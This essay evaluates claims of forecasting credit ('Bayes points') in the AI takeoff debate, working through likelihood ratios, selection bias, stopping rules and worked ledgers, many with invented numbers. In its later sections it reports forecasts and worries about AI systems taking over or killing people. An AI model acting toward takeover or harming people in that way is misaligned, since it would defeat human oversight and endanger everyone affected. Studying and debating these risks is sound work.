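The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts of superforecasters and experts in each field from a 2022 tournament. Neither group is a camp in the takeoff debate, but both gave probabilities for four AI results that later happened.

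| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, or six bits. But all four results could come from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. A superforecaster who learned of the MATH score would surely have raised the other three probabilities. If the four results count as one surprise, the combined ratio is only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The forecasters stated no conditional probabilities, so we can't tell where the true ratio lies between 2 and 65, but I would be surprised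 if it were near 65.

The same problem affects any list of benchmark records. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 language models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A model that sets one record will therefore probably set several, and scoring each record separately would count one improvement many times. To calculate the exact discount with the chain rule, we would need to know how far one surprising score should change a forecast of the next, but these percentages only describe how models differ from one another.

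The question arises over time with successive GPT models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gradualists give the first new model a 90% chance of staying on the performance trend set by earlier, smaller ones, and their opponents give it 70%. If it does, both sides trust the trend more and give the second model 95% and 88%. After two successes, they give the third 96% and 93%.

| Model | Gradualist view | Discontinuity view | Bits to gradualists |
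|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Second, given the first | 95% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Third, given both | 96% | 93% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.52 |

Treating the three as independent would give 1.09 bits, about twice as much. On these numbers, the series is mostly one test of whether scaling works, and each new model adds a little more evidence. A later model would count for more if the two sides had a new reason to disagree about it, such as a shortage of training text or a change in the training method.

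### Who chooses the events

Suppose a complete list has twenty independent events worth one bit each, ten for each side. The total is zero, which is even odds. A partisan who lists only five of the favorable events, all of them true, can report five bits, or 32 to 1. An opponent can do the same for the other side. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* calls such a person a "clever arguer", someone who makes only true statements but leaves out some of what they know.

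How far to correct for this depends on how the person chose what to report. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin biased to land either heads or tails two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips, the report provides three bits of evidence, or 8 to 1, for a bias toward heads. If they report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the ratio for a bias toward heads is 1 to 16.

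We can apply the same reasoning to the partisan's list. Suppose each of the twenty events favors the true view two thirds of the time, and the partisan lists five favorable events whenever there are at least five. If the partisan's view is true, there will almost certainly be enough. If it is false, there will still be enough 85% of the time. The list therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.85, or 1.18, which is about a quarter of a bit of evidence rather than five bits. This calculation requires knowing how many events the partisan could have chosen from, which readers of a blog post rarely know.

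The selection of evidence can be biased even when nobody is trying to support a side. Yudkowsky blamed part of his mistake about EfficientZero on what he called the "winner's curse of exciting news". Researchers tend to present their results in the most exciting way, and people notice the results that look most exciting, so the first reports of a breakthrough are likely to overstate it. Nobody announces a month of ordinary progress. Christiano similarly said that individual jumps have to be weighed against all the cases in which people improve on a benchmark only modestly.

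In the 2022 tournament, the choice of topic affected which group looked more accurate. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results but worse on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the corresponding forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

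Events that did not happen are easy to leave out, but they made a large difference in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Scoring only the questions on which something dramatic happened would have made that rule look very inaccurate.

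To prevent selection bias, the two sides should fix the list of events before they know any outcomes. Each side could choose half the events, and both should give a probability for every event on the list. Alternatively, they could use all the AI questions from an outside source, such as a forecasting tournament. Letting one side pick past events for the other to "predict" is riskier. Christiano was wary of this because the result would depend too much on who knew the history.

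### Stopping at a convenient moment

A scorer can also favor one side by choosing when to stop. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sets of forecasts for baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. One set comes from Las Vegas betting odds, and another from an imaginary Nationals fan who always gives the team a 60–80% chance of winning. Each forecast was made before its game, so we can add the bits.

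| After game | Nationals' record | Fan's lead over the betting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 wins, 0 losses | 1.90 bits |
| 5 | 2 wins, 3 losses | −1.11 bits |
| 7 | 4 wins, 3 losses | 0.27 bits |

The fan looks far better than the bookmakers after two games and far worse after five. If the bookmakers' odds were right, the guarantee that Polson and colleagues describe gives a rival at most a 27% chance of ever leading the bookmakers by 1.90 bits or more. The fan's lead was therefore not very surprising, even if someone had waited for the best moment to stop.

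Choe and Ramdas developed a method of comparing two forecasters that remains valid whenever the scorer stops. They used it to compare betting odds with the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight over 25,165 baseball games, and it took about 10,000 games to show that the betting odds were better on average. The takeoff debate will never have that many events. It should need far fewer, because the two baseball forecasters usually gave similar probabilities, and because the method makes almost no assumptions about how the games or forecasts arise and so needs more data to reach a conclusion. But a lead after five or six events is still only as strong as its total in bits. If the two sides agree on a stopping date in advance, neither can choose one that suits it.

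### Why one person's record is not enough

Christiano also asked how it would help him to learn that two of somebody's twenty predictions had come true. If the forecaster gave each of them a 10% chance, the record shows good calibration, which means that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. It doesn't show who forecast better, because that depends on the rival's numbers for the same twenty events:

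| Rival's probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% for every event | 0 bits |
| 30% for every event | 3.36 bits to the original forecaster |
| 50% for the two that happened, 5% for the other 18 | 6.05 bits to the rival |

The rival in the last row also got the overall count about right, expecting 1.9 events, but could tell which events were likely. Calibration measures whether someone's probabilities match how often events happen on average, and someone can achieve it by giving every event in a group the same well-chosen probability.

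A thorough public record also can't be turned into Bayes points without probabilities for the same events from both the forecaster and a rival. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* published results for all of the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025. For instance, *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but progress was slower. The group estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Because the group graded all of these predictions, readers don't have to worry about selection, but they still need probabilities from the group and a rival to calculate Bayes points.

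### A model ledger

The ledger below applies these rules to invented events and numbers. Both sides agreed in advance on the five events and a closing date, and each probability is conditional on the outcomes in the rows above it.

| Event | Gradualist view | Discontinuity view | Happened? | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue from AI coding tools stays near its trend this year | 85% | 70% | Yes | 0.28 bits to gradualists |
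| 2. It stays near its trend next year | 90% | 82% | Yes | 0.13 bits to gradualists |
| 3. A company with under 5% of the leader's budget takes first place on a chosen benchmark | 5% | 15% | Yes | 1.58 bits to the discontinuity view |
| 4. The same company takes first place on a second benchmark that month | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0 bits |
| 5. World output grows by more than 6% in either year | 10% | 4% | No | 0.09 bits to the discontinuity view |
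| Total | | | | 1.26 bits to the discontinuity view |

The total is a ratio of 2.4. Someone who began at even odds would end at about 71% for the discontinuity view.

Row 4 adds nothing to the total because, once the small company had won the first benchmark, both sides thought it equally likely to win the second. A scorer who treated the second win as a new surprise, at 15% against 5%, would add another 1.58 bits and triple the final ratio to 7.2. A partisan who then reported only rows 3 and 4 could claim 9 to 1, while a gradualist who reported only rows 1 and 2 could claim 1.3 to 1 in favor of gradualism.

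If any row has a range instead of a single ratio, the total needs a range too. The scorer adds up the lowest values in bits, then the highest, and includes the rows marked "no award" in both sums. Unresolved events should stay on the list with their probabilities, so that nobody can quietly drop one that is going badly.

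## Judging awards that people have made

In the model ledger, both sides agreed on the events and stated their probabilities in advance. People who award Bayes points in the takeoff debate have seldom done either. To judge one of their awards, we need to know what the event was, who chose it, who assigned it what probability and when, what the rival view implied, and whether any of this bears on takeoff.

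### Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson

Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate. He was judging a very long exchange and didn't name a specific event. In a comment on Jotto999's 2022 post, Daniel Kokotajlo took this to mean that Yudkowsky's old claims about AI now look closer to the truth than those of people like Hanson, and he agreed. Kokotajlo thought powerful AI would probably arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, not the 2060s or 2070s, and that people probably wouldn't assemble it from specialized modules made by different subcontractors.

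In the same comments, Christiano divided the debate into topics and reached a mixed verdict:

| Topic | Christiano's verdict in 2022 | Bearing on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about AI progress | Yudkowsky unusually good, Hanson unusually bad | Little, since it concerns timelines |
| General methods or engineering for each field | Yudkowsky unusually good, Hanson typical | Some |
| Whether a small group could quickly take over the world with AI | Looks even less likely than in 2008 | Direct |

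Hanson's timelines did badly because of his method. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability, and used their answers to forecast that reaching it would take about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had put progress in her field at 5% in 20 years, which at a constant rate leaves 380 years to go. Christiano gave OpenAI's model of the time ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell uses, and it got nine right.

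The third topic is the closest to takeoff, and people disagreed about how to measure it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano replied that even fewer had worked directly on those models, but that neither model came close to taking over the world, and that projects were growing fast. Ten months later Zack M. Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Habryka also objected to Christiano's description of the question as whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion, and the count doesn't bear on that objection. He was worried about an AI that kills most people with a cheap biological weapon, which would never show up as a company's growth.

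We can reconstruct a ratio for the narrower event that the leading language model of 2023 had more than 100 contributors. A probability of 80–95% seems fair for Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's is harder to estimate, because he could expect large projects to lead until a small one had the decisive insight, so 40–80% is a reasonable guess. The ratio is therefore between 1 and 2.4 in Hanson's favor, or 0 to 1.2 bits. The Cyc prediction gave Yudkowsky 0 to 3.6 bits. If the two events are independent, the total is between 1.2 bits for Hanson and 3.6 bits for Yudkowsky, and most of Yudkowsky's possible lead comes from the Cyc prediction, which provides little evidence about takeoff.

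In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result could range from about even to a clear win for Hanson depending on how much weight each topic gets. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's whole career and called his record "at best fairly mixed". Among other examples, he cited Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that his own small team would build AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

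Garfinkel said he had picked examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky because he thought Yudkowsky's admirers had overlooked them, so his list can't show how Yudkowsky did on average. Some readers also complained that Yudkowsky had never admitted specific errors. Rob Bensinger answered one of them with a quotation in which Yudkowsky says that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. That reader accepted the example but reasonably thought it minor compared with Yudkowsky's failed predictions of when superhuman AI would arrive.

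### The quarrel over track records

The argument about Hanson was part of a larger one about what counts as a track record. Jotto999 held that only a long series of scored forecasts does, like those Metaculus keeps for its users. Yudkowsky had no such series, yet he wrote as though he had anticipated events better than the people who did. Jotto999 first wrote in the post that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, but changed the word to "implied" after Kokotajlo pointed out that none of the quotations contained that claim.

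One of the quotations concerned Gato, a DeepMind model from May 2022 that could handle both text and games. When it appeared, forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their dates for a general AI system, and Yudkowsky mocked them for it. Kokotajlo thought the mockery was justified, since Gato combined methods that were already public. But David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine language and games in a single system, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato did so. Forecasters who are unsure what researchers will choose to build should change their forecasts when researchers build it. Yudkowsky had given no date for that question, so nobody can say that he would have scored better.

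A commenter defended a looser standard, under which someone like Elon Musk earns Bayes points by repeatedly succeeding. The commenter argued that such a person must be forecasting well implicitly, because long-term decisions only work if they fit the future. Jotto999 answered that Musk is famous for missing his own deadlines, and someone else added that success may simply lead to more success.

The second reply can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 founders each have an even chance of succeeding with any venture, whatever their judgment. About 31 of them will succeed five times in a row. If a first success brings money and contacts that raise the chance of each later success to 90%, about 328 will, so five successes in a row would be weak evidence of foresight.

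The commenter is right, though, that decisions can reveal the probabilities behind them. A company that spends $10 million on a project worth $40 million if it works, and nothing otherwise, presumably gives it at least a 25% chance. A competitor that turns down the same project presumably gives it less. If the project works, the first company was closer to the truth, but the ratio could be 26/24, barely above 1, or 90/5, which is 18. We can infer from such decisions who should get the points, but not how many. Even the first inference is uncertain in practice, because two companies seldom face the same costs and rewards.

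Bensinger complained that Jotto999 was inconsistent for refusing to count Yudkowsky's informal successes as a track record, then sharing Garfinkel's criticism, which relied on equally informal failures. He also thought such a narrow definition of a track record was odd in itself, since it would exclude both Linus Pauling's discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C.

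Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky tells people he anticipates events well while making forecasts that nobody can score, so it is reasonable to point out some that look wrong. This is only a partial answer. A few clear failures can refute someone who says he is nearly always right, but they can't show that Yudkowsky is a worse forecaster than Hanson or Metaculus without their forecasts for comparison. Here Bensinger is right that critics need to meet the standard they set. Jotto999 was also less strict than the slogan, granting that bets are better than nothing and that informal predictions carry some information.

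The two also disagreed about how much evidence scored forecasts would provide. Bensinger guessed that a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks from each prominent figure would provide perhaps 1–10% of the evidence about how well those people reason about powerful AI. The same predictions could be much stronger evidence about who forecasts benchmarks better, since a hundred independent questions like the Olympiad bet should yield odds of about 20 to 1. Bensinger's figure is low mostly because he doubts that this skill carries over to takeoff. But his side thinks progress in machine learning is very hard to predict, so he would update a good deal if somebody predicted it accurately years in advance. That claim is more useful than most of what either side said about track records, because it can be tested.

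### "A ton of Bayes points"

In 2025 a LessWrong user wrote that Yudkowsky "earns a ton of Bayes points" for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, within our lifetime. Yudkowsky had predicted this long before deep learning, the method behind today's models, became successful. The user recalled interviews from about 2010 in which Jürgen Schmidhuber was the only AI expert who agreed with Yudkowsky, while the other dozen or so said that the date was unknowable or that AGI might be impossible.

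Yudkowsky's rivals on this question are academics, and gradualists were on his side. When Christiano made the Olympiad bet, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, so he thought it could come within a lifetime. The likelihood ratio between the two views of takeoff is therefore close to 1.

Yudkowsky probably deserves credit over the academics, but how much depends on how we describe the event. Suppose he gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2060, and the academics gave it 10%. If it does arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 8 in his favor, or 3 bits. But in 2001 he expected AGI around 2010. Suppose he then put 50% of his probability before 2011, and the academics put only 1% there. The full outcome would be that AGI arrived between 2011 and 2060. Yudkowsky gave that 30% and the academics 9%, so the ratio falls to 3.3, or 1.7 bits. These probabilities are invented,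 but the phrase "within our lifetime" hides a real loss of the same kind. Someone who scores only what Yudkowsky believed after he dropped the early dates can use the higher figure, but should say so.

There is also no agreement that AGI has arrived. Experts have moved toward Yudkowsky's view, which makes him likely to win these points but isn't enough to award them yet.

The same user gave more credit to Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, who had named fairly exact dates decades in advance, but doubted that anyone should have believed them at the time. Dozens of other people had made confident forecasts that turned out wrong. A simple calculation supports this doubt. Suppose one in a hundred people who name a date has real insight. Those with insight have a 50% chance of coming within a couple of years of the truth, and those without it have a 2% chance. A forecaster who comes that close earns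 a likelihood ratio of 25, or 4.6 bits, which would be the largest award in the debate. But the starting odds were 1 to 99, so the chance that this forecaster has real insight is only about 20%.

### Credit for foreseeing what scaling would do

Scaling means making AI models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. People often credit OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who worked there before Anthropic, with seeing early how far scaling would go. Yudkowsky listed himself, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as people with a good record. Another forum user wrote that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind who expected AGI in the later 2020s had "totally called" the progress of the previous two years.

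That user admitted having no sources at hand, only memories of something said after a talk and something on Twitter. The user then added that Christiano and Cotra had predicted it too, although both had much longer timelines. If so, the award goes to everyone who believed in scaling, including gradualists.

Anyone who credits OpenAI with foresight also has to specify whether they mean in 2016 or in 2019. According to the user who praised Yudkowsky, the company was mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and was not convinced that training on text was the way forward until early GPT models showed promise.

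One number is available from the skeptical side, or at least from someone who was unsure. A commenter reported having given about a 20% chance in 2016 that scaling up existing methods would be enough for AGI without any major breakthrough. If somebody at OpenAI had said 60% (an invented figure), they would score 1.6 bits more than the commenter if the idea proved right. But the commenter gave the 20% from memory years later, and people still argue about how many of the advances since 2016 count as breakthroughs.

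OpenAI's willingness to pay for large training runs is better evidence than any of these recollections. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought scaling was more likely to work than did competitors who could have afforded similar runs but did not try them. As with the company that spends $10 million, this shows who was closer to the truth but not how large the award should be.

Predicting that scaling would work is also easier than predicting how fast. In March 2025 Todd predicted that the four main drivers of progress, including larger training runs and letting models compute for longer before they answer, would keep working through 2028. They have so far, which would win him points. But he also extrapolated the trend in AI abilities to the end of 2026, and he would lose points because those numbers were too low.

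Another of Amodei's forecasts bears more directly on takeoff. He says AI could raise economic growth to something like 10–15% a year, and gradualists expect growth of that kind before AI becomes far superhuman. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) disagree. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. "Could" and "extremely unlikely" are not probabilities, but both sides could easily turn this disagreement into a scored question with a defined measure and a deadline.

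### Whether anything since 2018 bears on takeoff

In 2025 people argued about this under posts by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. One commenter asked what evidence from the years since Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" could have changed anyone's mind about the debate. World output had not doubled in four years, and AI had made no visible difference to it. The commenter argued that takeoff, as Christiano defined it, had not started, so nobody could have observed its speed.

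Somebody replied that takeoff had begun before AGI, with programs that beat most humans in some areas and already made programmers and mathematicians more productive. People had previously pictured takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence.

The first commenter gave a good answer. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world first, and by 2025 it clearly had not. So anyone who thinks takeoff has begun or will come within a few years is describing something much closer to what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

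The argument is conditional, and the commenter did not expect a takeoff soon, so no points can be awarded yet. By this argument, though, the gradualist view would lose points if the economy changed little right up until superintelligence arrived.

The doubling test could miss a fast takeoff if Moll and Imas are correct about how slowly the economy responds to AI. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2028, while the economy is growing at 3% a year. Growth then rises slowly, world output doubles between 2038 and 2042, and the first one-year doubling comes in 2060. The test would record a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling came first, and gradualists would get the points, even though AI had become far superhuman ten years before that doubling began. On Yudkowsky's view this could not happen, because nobody would survive until 2038, but a scorer can't assume that. It would be safer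 to add a second question about how fast output grew in the four years before superintelligence.

### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. A takeover here means that AI systems control what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, then asked him about the next year alone. Christiano said the risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than to 1%, and there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if nobody slows down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking for himself.

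In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as generally very happy with many of his past predictions about AI. Mowshowitz adds that the world Christiano described is close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano's assessment is an informal award to himself, and like Yudkowsky's it earns no Bayes points.

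His timelines have changed. In a 2023 interview he gave 15% for very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If we spread the 15% evenly over seven years, it comes to about 2.3% a year, or odds of 1 to 43. His new figure for the coming year is odds of 1 to 2. Moving from one to the other requires a likelihood ratio of about 21, or 4.4 bits. This comparison is rough, because the two events may not be the same and he assumes for the new figure that nobody slows down. It still suggests that, in his own judgment, he has seen a lot of evidence for short timelines in three years.

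Treating this change as evidence in itself is reasonable up to a point, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, had already been shortening his timelines because of recent events, and wrote that the interview added "further fuel" to the process. He gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's expertise. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who has already updated on both should update on Christiano's forecast only to the extent that he knows or understands something beyond them.

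Suppose an expert who had seen the same public evidence would raise his forecast this far 90% of the time if superintelligence were near, and 75% of the time if it were not. His change of mind has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, or 0.26 bits. A reader who had never heard of the METR report should update much more, because for that reader the forecast is also indirect evidence of what the report found.

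The date of a forecast change can also mislead. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November updates looked like people correcting their earlier failure to update. He thought anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace should have made much of the change months before. If he is right, many people can change their forecasts in the same month without much new evidence having arrived that month.

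All of this concerns timelines. Christiano's change of mind would favor the discontinuity view only if it were more likely under an abrupt takeoff than under a gradual one. When he said in the interview that he saw very little chance of a transition "that looks smooth", he was explaining why people would probably need to slow the process down, not withdrawing his claim that AI abilities improve continuously. In Toronto he said that the field had recently seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad happened. Gradualists predicted visible warnings of that kind, although Yudkowsky had always allowed for precursors.

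The economic half of the gradualist view is less secure. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One slower period is weak evidence, but if AI becomes superhuman within a year, there will be no time for the large economic effects that gradualists expected first. The closest thing to a stated probability for that outcome is the 30% Christiano gave a fast takeoff in 2022. If Yudkowsky would have given it 95%, which is a guess, superintelligence by November 2027 would give him a 1.7-bit advantage over Christiano. Christiano's one-third forecast makes that outcome look more likely than before, but those points can't be awarded until it happens. If the companies slow down, we will never find out whether the forecast was right, because it assumed they wouldn't.

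### The awards compared

In the table, a ratio above 1 favors whoever is receiving the award.

| Award | Stated numbers | Reconstructed ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky did better than Hanson | None | 0.4–12, from Cyc and team size | No award. Yudkowsky looks better on timelines, and Hanson may lead on the size of AI projects |
| Yudkowsky foresaw Gato's importance better than Metaculus | Johnston's dates, none from Yudkowsky | None | No award |
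| Yudkowsky earned "a ton" for expecting AGI within a lifetime | None | 3.3–8 over academics, with invented numbers; about 1 over gradualists | Probably deserved on timelines once AGI arrives, but irrelevant to takeoff |
| OpenAI and Amodei foresaw scaling | One outsider's 20%, from memory | Above 1 over skeptics; about 1 over Christiano and Cotra | Deserved, but of unknown size and nearly irrelevant to takeoff |
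| Events since 2018 favor one view of takeoff | None | None | No award until both sides define when takeoff starts |
| Christiano's new forecast favors the discontinuity view | 15% by 2030, then one in three within a year | About 1.2 on timelines, with invented numbers; close to 1 on takeoff | No award now, but the event he forecasts could earn one |
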